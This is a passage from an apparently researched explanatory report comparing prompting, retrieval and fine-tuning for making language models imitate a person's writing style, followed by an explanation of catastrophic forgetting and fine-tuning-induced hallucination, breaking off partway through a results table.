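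- Acquaintances judged whether emails were credible or looked like a bot's work. They were suspicious of 24% of the real emails, 28% of Panza's, 32% of those from a version trained on 75 emails, and 64% of the unadapted model's. Each figure rests on only 25 emails, and participants could tidy the drafts before anyone saw them.

A draft can match a person's style and still get the facts wrong. In one published example, a model trained on the emails of Sara, an Enron employee, was told to write an email proposing a meeting and saying that the writer would be in the office on Thursday afternoon and Friday. It produced a short, plausible note saying that she would be out on Friday.

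### LLaMA-2 and ten authors

Liu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters directly on books by ten authors, from Samuel Richardson to George Orwell, without instructions. Each adapted model continued 100 opening phrases. They compared the continuations with the author's prose on vocabulary (such as nouns, adjectives and different words per sentence), syntax (the mix of simple, compound and complex sentences) and surface form (punctuation, sentence length and word length). They also tested the unadapted model with ten excerpts in its prompt.

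| Measure | Ten excerpts in the prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary error | 3.31 | 1.39 |
| Syntax error | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Surface error | 4.68 | 2.04 |
| Classifier picks the right author | 68% | 88% |

On average, the adapter came closer than the ten excerpts to the author's vocabulary and surface form, but no closer on syntax. It beat the excerpts on both vocabulary and surface form for only five of the ten authors, and much of its lead in surface form came from one author, Vernon Lee, for whom the error fell from 23.0 to 2.3. Most of the vocabulary and surface features are also counts per sentence, which rise and fall with sentence length, so the adapter may mainly have learned how long each author's sentences are.

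To keep the model from learning content along with style, the researchers used a program to tag people's names and left those names out of the loss, though the model could still read them as context. This reduced the copying of names for all ten authors, not just Wodehouse and Austen. The classifier's average accuracy fell from 91% to 70%. For Orwell it fell from 98% to 16%, even though the vocabulary and surface errors for him fell slightly, so the classifier had probably been relying on names there too. The method does nothing about places, plots or favourite subjects.

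### One adapter per person on a shared model

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed OPPU, a system that gives every user a private adapter. They first trained Llama-2-7B on other people's data to do the task, such as writing headlines. They then froze the model and, for each of 100 very active users, trained one adapter on that user's history. Training all 100 adapters in sequence took between 12 minutes and 12 hours, depending on the task.

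All the users share the frozen model. With OPPU's settings, an adapter has about 4.2 million values, or roughly 8 megabytes at two bytes each. A thousand adapters would take up less space than the model, which needs about 13 gigabytes. How many people can share the model depends on storage and on how quickly a server can switch between adapters.

These are OPPU's ROUGE-1 scores on the writing tasks in LaMP:

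| Task | No personal data | One retrieved text | Adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| Paper titles | 0.476 | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.522 |
| Tweets | 0.527 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

Combining the adapter with retrieved text worked best, but on tweets the adapter alone did worse than a single retrieved text. OPPU had larger gains in predicting preferences, such as which tag a user would give a film, where its accuracy rose from 48% to 60%. These results are better evidence that an adapter can store a person's tastes than that it can store their prose style.

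### Later experiments

Panza, OPPU and the ten-author study all date from 2024 and used models that are now old. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a private adapter is personal by comparing OPPU adapters trained separately for different users. They found that 32 directions of change, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in adapters they had left out of the analysis. Their own system learns the common part once and fits only eight numbers for each new person. It beat OPPU on all six LaMP tasks they tried. Eight numbers may be enough to predict star ratings, but LaMP doesn't test whether they can capture the distinctive habits in Dana's emails.

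Results on longer texts are less consistent. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, trained adapters for 50 amateur fiction writers. With Qwen3-4B, the adapters raised the typical probability of each token in the writer's unseen text by about 60%, while retrieval raised it by 6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters did no better than retrieval. Deng attributes this to that model's heavier training as an assistant. This is possible, but Panza successfully changed the style of the closely related Llama-3-8B, so the fine-tuning recipe may matter as much.

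Chakravorty's adapters made text less machine-like but no closer to the researcher's own style. Five judging models rated the rewrites 22% less AI-like than the paraphrases they started from. But a classifier trained to recognise the researcher's prose gave the rewrites a probability of 0.51 to 0.53, barely on the human side of its boundary. The test covered one user and a rather formal genre, so the results may be due as much to the nature of scientific papers as to the adapters.

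### How much text is enough?

Wang and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their study, arguing in part that ordinary users supply too few samples for it. That is true of someone who pastes in five emails, but many office workers have hundreds of sent emails.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues retrained Panza for seven people on smaller sets of emails. With 25 emails, it reached about 90% of its full-set BLEU score and about 85% of its full-set MAUVE score. With 75 to 100, the BLEU score was essentially the same as with the full set, but the MAUVE score required more emails to reach that level. An average Panza email is about 100 tokens long, so 75 of them contain only 5,000 or 6,000 words.

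Liu and colleagues needed far more text. When they fine-tuned a model on 4,000 tokens of an author's books, a classifier matched the model's output to the right one of ten authors 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. The figure rose to 44% with 28,000 tokens, 81% with 56,000 and 88% with 80,000.

Differences in training explain part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues used three epochs regardless of the amount of text, so training on the smallest set adjusted the adapter only about a twentieth as many times as training on the largest. Panza compensated for small sets with up to eleven epochs and, for the very smallest, larger adjustments. Emails are also more conventional than novels, and BLEU is an easier test than picking one author out of ten. For an email assistant, 75 to 100 emails seem a sensible minimum, while essays or fiction may need 40,000 words or more. Someone with fewer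 than 25 emails is probably better off putting them in a prompt.

### Memorised sentences, copied topics and pet phrases

Extra epochs let a model learn more from a small set of texts, but they also make overfitting more likely. If the model sees the same 25 emails eleven times, it can lower its loss by memorising them, and may then repeat whole sentences in new drafts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports checking that no generated passage repeated the training books word for word. Dana could count the long runs of words that the model's drafts share with her old emails, and compare that with how many her real emails share with one another.

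Topics leak from the training texts into new drafts in the same way. If most of Dana's training emails concern weddings, a draft about a conference may mention a florist. An adapter doesn't switch off automatically when a request is unrelated to the training texts. *User as Engram* (2026) makes this point about per-user LoRA, which alters every computation the model performs. Using more varied training texts and putting all the necessary facts in the instructions both help.

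A fine-tuned model can overuse pet phrases even when training goes well. Suppose 14 of Dana's 20 emails open with "Right, quick one". A well-trained model gives that opening a probability of about 70%. But many systems always pick the most likely token, or pick likely tokens more often than their probabilities imply, so nearly every draft will open that way, even when it doesn't suit the subject. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities brings the rate back towards 70%, but also produces more odd word choices elsewhere.

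Another remedy is to turn the adapter down by multiplying the correction that LoRA adds to the model by a number between 0 and 1 when the model is writing, which requires no retraining. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) tried this with an adapter trained to stop a model from overusing one rhetorical figure, the "not this but that" self-correction. The figure became steadily rarer as the setting increased, and was 92% less frequent at full strength than with the adapter off. That adapter was trained to remove a habit common to language models, not to imitate a person's style, so it's uncertain whether Dana could reduce her "Right, quick one" this way without losing the rest of her style.

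## Which method comes closer to the person in direct comparisons?

Fine-tuning usually matches a person's style more closely than putting samples in the prompt, when both methods use the same model and the test judges style directly. The largest gain so far was for famous novelists, whose books supply far more training text than most people have. Results conflict for short texts scored by word overlap, and one large study found that retrieved samples helped much more than fine-tuning. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured and how well their models could already do the task.

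### Novelists and their imitators

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon released *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* in October 2025. They hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 celebrated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writer, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content.

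For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage the outline came from. Readers compared a human imitation with an AI one, without knowing which was which. They judged style by choosing the imitation closer to the author's real passage, and judged quality from the two imitations alone. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

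| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | AI text chosen, prompted | AI text chosen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 27% | 58% |
| Public, style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 51% | 80% |
| Public, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 57% | 70% |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If experts choose the AI text 74% of the time, the odds of their choosing it are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and the odds of their choosing the human text are 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or about 8.1. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human text.

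An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts chose the AI text nearly three times as often as the human text, not eight times. When there are only two options, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. The paper also describes "six- to eight-fold preferences" among experts for the human writers over prompted text, but converting those ratios back into shares, as in the table's prompted column, gives something closer to two and a half times. The difference between fine-tuned and prompted text is still very large. At the low end of its 95% interval, the fine-tuned text was chosen for style about 68% of the time, while the prompted text, at the high end of its own, was chosen only about 35% of the time.

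The experts' choices are better evidence about style than the public's. When judging the style of prompted text, the experts scored 0.58 for agreement and the public scored 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, similar groups of judges explained their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, syntax and imagery.

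Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs of machine writing. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% (one of 30) of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that readers changed their minds because fine-tuning got rid of habits such as clichés, but their analysis only partly supports this. Among experts, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between a prompted text's detection score and readers' dislike of it. The three features they measured accounted for 25.4% together, which leaves most of the link unexplained.

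### How far the novelists' result reaches

No reader compared a fine-tuned text with a prompted one. Readers compared each with a human imitation instead, which gives weaker evidence for fine-tuning than a direct comparison would. However, the human passages were the same for the 30 authors in both conditions. For 29 of those 30 authors, fine-tuning raised the share of readers who chose the AI text for style, and the median rise was 34 percentage points. The indirect design alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

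The choice of models is a bigger problem. The prompting results average three models, while all the fine-tuned texts came from GPT-4o, the only one of the three that customers could fine-tune at the time. GPT-4o may have been better or worse than the other two at following the prompt. There were also only 30 fine-tuned texts, one per author, although many people read each one.

The researchers also generated a new text whenever a fine-tuned one left out required content or repeated the author's original wording. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies, but they describe no such step for the prompted texts. This probably improved the quality ratings. It is less likely to have improved the style ratings, since the corrections would tend to pull the text towards GPT-4o's own style.

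For someone like Dana, the main difficulty is the amount of text. The authors had published between two and 22 books, and within that range the gain from fine-tuning barely correlated with the amount of text. But even two books of ordinary length contain at least 100,000 words, while fifty emails of the length in the Panza study contain fewer than 4,000, so this result doesn't show that a little text is enough. The benefit could easily still be rising steeply at 4,000 words and level off before 100,000, which is roughly the pattern Liu and colleagues found with their ten authors.

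The novelists' fame may also have helped. GPT-4o's original training data probably included a good deal of writing by and about them, and the fine-tuning instructions named each one. Some of the fine-tuning may have brought out knowledge of them that the model already had, and it has no such knowledge of Dana.

### The same model on titles, tweets and headlines

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of different models by prompting and fine-tuning the same two, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took three writing tasks from the LaMP benchmark, with 50 people for each. The prompted model saw five of the person's texts. The researchers had tried up to 20 and found that five worked best, which fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that extra samples add little. For fine-tuning, they trained a LoRA adapter on up to 50 of the person's texts for 40 epochs. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

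| Task | Qwen, prompted | Qwen, fine-tuned | Llama, prompted | Llama, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles | 0.372 | 0.461 | 0.283 | 0.382 |
| Tweets | 0.337 | 0.388 | 0.203 | 0.281 |
| Headlines | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.109 | 0.115 |
| Average | 0.271 | 0.321 | 0.198 | 0.259 |

Fine-tuning won every comparison, by an average of 18% with Qwen and 31% with Llama. (The paper's main subject is a third method, which imitates the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights.)

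These gains probably overstate how much the models learned about each person. A model trained on 50 abstract-title pairs learns what research paper titles look like in general, including their length, as well as how this researcher writes them. The study has no control model trained on other people's titles, which would have separated the two effects. Tweets are a slightly better test because the training data contained only the person's own tweets, with nothing to rewrite, so the model could not simply have learned the task. It could still have learned how tweets differ from an assistant's usual prose.

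### Retrieval far ahead of adapters

Salemi and Zamani (2024) got nearly the opposite result on the same benchmark in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They tested FlanT5-XXL, an older model with 11 billion weights, on all seven LaMP tasks. They gave one version four texts retrieved from the person's history, and for another they trained an adapter on the whole history for 50 epochs. On average, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92% and adapters by 1.07%. Combining them gave a total gain of 15.98% over the unpersonalised model, though the abstract calls this a "further improvement".

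These averages hold up fairly well. Recalculating them from the study's rounded scores, with the best adapter size for each measure, gives about 15.1%, 1.1% and 15.7%. But they mix writing with classification, and one of the biggest gains from retrieval was in predicting which paper a researcher would cite, where accuracy rose from 50% to 67%. That is useful, but it has nothing to do with how the researcher writes. On the four writing tasks, the ROUGE-1 scores were:

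| Task | No personal data | Adapter | Retrieved texts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Paper titles | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.481 |
| Email subjects | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Tweets | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

Retrieval helped most with email subjects, probably because people write many emails about the same matter and often reuse words from earlier subject lines. On tweets, the closest of these tasks to ordinary prose, a system that picked the best search method for each request raised the score by only 0.012. With plain keyword search, the scores for tweets and titles were slightly lower than those of the unpersonalised model.

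For tweets, the adapters had an average of only 16 examples per person, and they were trained to complete a tweet from its opening words but tested on rewriting one. Adapters did best on email subjects, which Salemi and Zamani attribute to the emails being private and therefore new to the model. If that is right, fine-tuning should suit private individuals fairly well, but the gain was only 0.008, and retrieval gained twelve times as much on the same emails.

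Salemi and Zamani found that in five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help people with more stored texts. Retrieval overall was less likely to help them, perhaps because a larger collection is harder to search well. Generating paper titles was an exception to the adapter result. The researchers suspect that people with long publication lists had not written many of the papers themselves. In 17 of the 18 cases where an adapter made results worse, the person was not the main author of most of the papers in the training set. The researchers recorded only whether each person's score went up or down, and excluded people whose score stayed the same, so the analysis can't show how much fifty more emails would help.

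The two studies trained their adapters for a similar number of epochs, so a lack of training doesn't explain the disagreement. The models' different starting points probably do. Without any personal data, FlanT5-XXL scored 0.478 on titles, 0.449 on tweets and 0.176 on headlines, better than the fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on all three. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different sets of people, but it suggests that FlanT5-XXL could already write a title in the expected form, while the newer models had to learn it. An adapter for FlanT5-XXL only had to add what was specific to the person, and training it on a few dozen short texts added very little.

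Tan and colleagues also used a model that had learned the tasks in advance. Their results fall between the other two, and neither adapters nor retrieval did better on every writing task.

### DITTO, or learning from the model's own drafts

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposed DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer than ten texts. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the person's words more likely but does nothing specifically to discourage the model's usual stock phrases. DITTO does both by treating everything the model writes as worse than what the person wrote.

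Training starts with a short round of ordinary fine-tuning on the person's texts. The model then writes several drafts for each of the original tasks. Suppose Dana's real email begins "Bad news about the marquee" and the model's draft begins "I hope you are well". The training program pairs the two, marks Dana's email as the preferred one, and adjusts the adapter to reduce this loss:

−log σ( β log [p(real)/p₀(real)] − β log [p(draft)/p₀(draft)] )

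Here p is the probability the model now gives the whole text, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first round gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the probabilities must shift to make the loss small. At first p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of the probability of Dana's email to that of the draft rises above its value in the frozen copy. This method of learning from pairs is called direct preference optimisation, and developers also use it to train general assistants on people's ratings.

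The model then writes new drafts, and the process repeats. In each batch of training pairs, 70% compare the person's text with a current draft and 20% compare it with an older one. The remaining 10% compare a later draft with an earlier one, on the assumption that the model has improved. Seven emails can produce hundreds of pairs this way. When the researchers generated all the drafts at the start instead of writing new ones each round, DITTO's win rate fell from 70% to 57%.

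They tested DITTO on 20 authors, half of whom had written emails and blog posts and half news articles, with seven training texts each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was closer to a real text by the author. In a separate study, 16 people supplied four emails each and then chose between unlabelled drafts for new tasks. The table shows how often each method won against all the others in the test, including models that had seen no samples:

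| Method | Emails and blog posts | News | Study with 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, samples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | not included |
| GPT-4, samples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

With the same small model, ordinary fine-tuning beat prompting on both kinds of text, even with only seven training texts. But it was unreliable, with a win rate on emails and blog posts that ranged from 18% for one author to 86% for another, while DITTO's stayed between 58% and 82%. DITTO had the highest average in every column, although its lead over prompted GPT-4 on emails and blog posts was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it tends to favour text that sounds like its own, which should, if anything, have lowered DITTO's win rates.

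In the study with people, each method took part in 128 comparisons. DITTO won 88, while ordinary fine-tuning and prompted GPT-4 were nearly tied at 71 and 66. GPT-4 won only 60 when participants wrote their own prompts, though many of them were doctoral students who were used to prompting. Participants could start their sample emails from a GPT-4 draft and typically changed a little under half of it, so the samples weren't entirely their own work. They also chose the email they preferred, which may not always have been the one that sounded most like them.

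Going from one text to three improved DITTO's win rate by about 12% in relative terms, and going to seven brought the total improvement to only 15%. Too many rounds of training made DITTO worse, probably through overfitting. Trial-error-explain prompting also contrasts real texts with failed drafts, but does so in the prompt. The success of both methods suggests that a model learns a style better when it is given its failed drafts along with the real texts.

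### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between these comparisons comes from the choice of measure. Fine-tuning Mistral beat prompting it when GPT-4 judged the style of the output, and fine-tuning came closer on vocabulary and surface form when Liu and colleagues counted features of their ten authors' prose. Human experts also favoured fine-tuning, though only indirectly, in the study of novelists. Retrieval did best on LaMP, where the score rises with shared words, which retrieved texts can supply without improving the style. The main exception is Deng's adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, which predicted the writers' unseen stories no better than retrieval did.

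The number of texts only partly explains the results. With Mistral, fine-tuning on seven texts was enough to beat prompting, while fine-tuning FlanT5-XXL on dozens had almost no effect. The length of the texts probably matters more, because one news article contains more of a person's prose than 16 tweets. The task also matters, because a title or headline leaves very little room for style.

The quality of the model can matter more than the choice of method. Many of the strongest models are available only through their developers' services, and users often can't fine-tune them, so the practical choice is between prompting a strong model and fine-tuning a weaker one. On emails and blog posts, GPT-4 prompted with samples beat the smaller Mistral with ordinary fine-tuning, but lost to Mistral fine-tuned with DITTO. All of these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show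 whether a good prompt for a current model would still lose. Gupta and Ishihara got poor imitations from most of the leading models at the turn of 2026, which suggests that prompting had not caught up by then.

### Using both methods together

Adding retrieved texts to a fine-tuned model generally helps a little. Tan and colleagues found that the combination did 1.93% better than their adapters alone and 2.48% better than retrieval alone, averaged over the seven LaMP tasks. Salemi and Zamani found that adding adapters to retrieval improved results on four of the seven tasks, but the average gain was about half a percent.

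The way they combined the two may have limited the gain. They trained each adapter without retrieved texts in the input and added those texts only during testing, so the adapter had no practice using them. Training with retrieved texts in the input might work better, provided that those texts don't include the one the model is learning to write.

Since both studies used LaMP, neither shows whether combining retrieval with an adapter sounds more like the person than an adapter alone. The better reason to combine them is that they supply different things. An adapter trained on Dana's emails in March can reproduce the way she breaks bad news, but it doesn't contain the price she quoted a customer in June. Retrieval can add the email with that price to the prompt.

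## Why can fine-tuning make a model lose what it knew?

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 sums that add 1 to a number from 1 to 9, in either order. Once it got them all right, they trained it on the 17 sums that add 2. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999), its accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

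McCloskey and Cohen called this sudden loss catastrophic interference. The current name, catastrophic forgetting, also covers slow or partial losses.

Fine-tuned language models rarely collapse as that network did. French describes later work in which a network first learned a random sample from a highly regular domain, and learning new material from the same domain then no longer caused catastrophic forgetting. Language is also full of regularities, and a language model learns from an enormous sample of it before fine-tuning, which probably partly protects the model from forgetting.

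### Shared weights, and a loss that leaves out the past

A neural network uses the same weights for many things it has learned, so the weights that help it write one person's emails also help it answer questions about chemistry. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to reduce a loss computed only from the new texts. An adjustment that improves the emails but makes the chemistry answers worse still lowers that loss.

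A model with just two weights can show this. It takes a pair of numbers x as input, multiplies each number by its own weight, and adds the results, which gives w·x. The weights start at w = (1, 0). The old case is the input (1, 0), for which the model correctly outputs 1. The new case is the input (0.6, 0.8), for which the model outputs 0.6 but the correct answer is 0.

Suppose the loss is half the squared error on the new case. Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is the error times the input: 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). With a step size of 1, training subtracts this gradient from the weights.

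| Weights | Old case (should be 1) | New case (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before training | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.64, −0.48), after one step | 0.64 | 0 |
| (1, −0.75), never reached | 1 | 0 |

The step fixes the new case but lowers the old answer from 1 to 0.64. The drop of 0.36 is the error on the new case (0.6) times the overlap between the two inputs (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6). If the new input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the old answer would have stayed at 1.

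The model had enough capacity, since the weights (1, −0.75) get both cases right. Training stopped before reaching those weights because the loss on the new case was already zero. If the loss had also included the old case, as in replay, training would have continued towards them.

But larger networks can run out of capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model of 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even when the loss penalised changes to its earlier behaviour. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. This may matter for personal fine-tuning, because developers often train small models, the kind that run on a laptop, for a very long time relative to their size.

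A LoRA adapter can cause the same losses while it is on, since it affects every request, but switching it off restores the original model exactly.

### Knowledge that is gone, and knowledge that no longer comes out

A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may still have the information. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the experiment with sums and then retrained the network on the ones it had forgotten. Its score rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. Surviving memory doesn't fully explain that speed, because the network was also learning sums with 3, which were new to it, and did about as well on those for the first five passes. Over 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the forgotten sums than on the new ones. French adds that later researchers found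 cases of deeper forgetting.

Kotha and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for language models, in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. A prompt rarely specifies its task completely, so the model's output depends on an implicit guess about what kind of text should follow. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, summarise the claim as fine-tuning skewing that guess rather than erasing capabilities. One way to write the idea is:

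p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, task)

where the sum runs over the tasks that the prompt might be setting. On this account, fine-tuning mostly changes the first factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model treats a factual question as a question 90% of the time and as a cue for an email 10% of the time. It answers correctly 95% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, or about 87% overall. If training on Dana's emails changes the split to 30% and 70%, the overall figure drops to about 36%, although the model is as good as ever at answering what it treats as a question.

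If the explanation is right, rewording the prompt should restore the ability, and Kotha and colleagues found that it sometimes does. Harmon and colleagues saw something similar in models trained further on computer code. When asked who was president of the US, such a model might respond and then continue into code, with the answer buried inside. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

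In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the model still has the knowledge but its link to the earlier task has been disturbed. In their experiments, the first few training steps on a new task were enough to disturb that link.

Some losses reverse without retraining on the old material. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model the biographies of two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with those of only one group. Recall of the other group's facts collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly and permanently declined. Since those facts never reappeared in training, the model must have still stored them when recall collapsed.

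The collapse happened because training pushed the model's internal representations of the people in both the old and new facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hid the old answers but left the differences between the old facts largely intact. The shared shift shrank once the model had learned the new facts individually, and subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse. The slow decline came from small changes to individual facts, which kept accumulating and did not reverse.

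Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, also found a fast change followed by a slow one. They trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but they could still interpret those rules correctly in input for orders of magnitude more training steps. The time needed to suppress a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The time needed to lose the underlying representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time to suppress a rule and quadruple the time to lose its representation.

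These experiments mostly use artificial data, but Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. A model fine-tuned on Dana's emails might similarly stop producing "unfortunately" long before it became any worse at interpreting the word. Training on 75 emails takes few steps, so most of what such a model seems to lose is probably still there. A wrong answer is still a problem for the user, but it is worth trying a clearer prompt before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

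### Distance from the original model's outputs

Two models can learn the same new task equally well and forget very different amounts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model will forget. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Some runs used ordinary fine-tuning on supplied answers. Others used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the model's earlier abilities.

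The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives an output y, p(y) is the probability after training, and the result is averaged over prompts from the new task. Suppose the original model opens 90% of emails with "Hi" and 10% with "Right". The divergence is 0.37 for a fine-tuned model that uses each half the time and 1.76 for one that swaps the original proportions.

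One test of the idea used a small image classifier that had to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer. Forgetting was measured on pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct labels calculated to move the classifier least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from staying close to the original model rather than from the training method itself.

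The finding about reinforcement learning may be less general than the finding about distance. Harmon and colleagues compared models that developers had trained to reason step by step and saw similar forgetting with both methods. But those models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison was less controlled.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities. Part of the reason may be that the inputs for old and new tasks overlap. In the two-weight model, the overlap is 0.6, so each training step on the new case moves the old answer 0.6 times as far as the new one. In a language model, the overlap varies between abilities, but a larger change to the new outputs should still tend to disturb the old ones more.

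*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the link is causal. Penalizing changes in the model's outputs cut the loss of known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, while penalizing changes in its weights reduced it much less.

Training a model to imitate a person makes it hard to keep the model close to its original behavior. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tasks, many different outputs counted as correct, so training could favor those close to what the model already produced. To write like Dana, the model has to change how it writes. Fine-tuning on her emails also trains it on sentences it would not have written, and Shenfeld and colleagues found more forgetting under that condition.

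### Odd spellings and rare words

Some of a person's words should change the model more than others. Training raises the score of each word the person wrote, with a push equal to 1 minus the probability the model already gave that word. A word the model gave a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1, while a word it gave 0.002 gets a push of 0.998. Bland text therefore changes the model very little, because the model would have written much the same thing.

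Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derived a mathematical limit on how much a model can forget in one training step. When the steps are small, the limit is roughly proportional to

learning rate × √(loss on the current batch of training text).

Suppose Dana writes "tmrw" and the model gave it a probability of 0.002, for a loss of 6.2. If she had written "tomorrow" and the model had given it a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 0.69. The limit would be about three times as high for a batch made up entirely of words as improbable as "tmrw" as for a batch of words as probable as "tomorrow". In real emails, an odd spelling is averaged with the ordinary words around it, so the limit would differ less between two people's emails.

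This is a reason to expect more forgetting from eccentric writing, but the formula gives only the most that a model could forget, and actual forgetting may be far below that. Prashant and colleagues tested their work on Galician, chemistry and the biographies of invented authors, not on anyone's personal style. A spelling that Dana uses in every email soon becomes probable during training and then adds little to the loss. Names and rare words that appear only once or twice may keep the loss high for longer. Leaving all the improbable words out of training would reduce the risk, but those words are a large part of what makes the emails sound like Dana.

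### Unfamiliar facts and invented answers

Fine-tuning on names and other unfamiliar facts may also make the model give false answers to questions it used to get right. Researchers call confident false answers hallucinations. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

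To establish what the model knew, they asked it each question ten times, using a different set of four worked examples each time. Each time, they collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions that it had to answer from memory.

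The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a validation set usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned only a few of the unknown facts, and at that point they did almost no harm. After 50 epochs the model had memorised the whole training set, and the damage was plain. The table shows accuracy on all the test questions, and on those about facts that the original model had reliably known:

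| Facts in the training set | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
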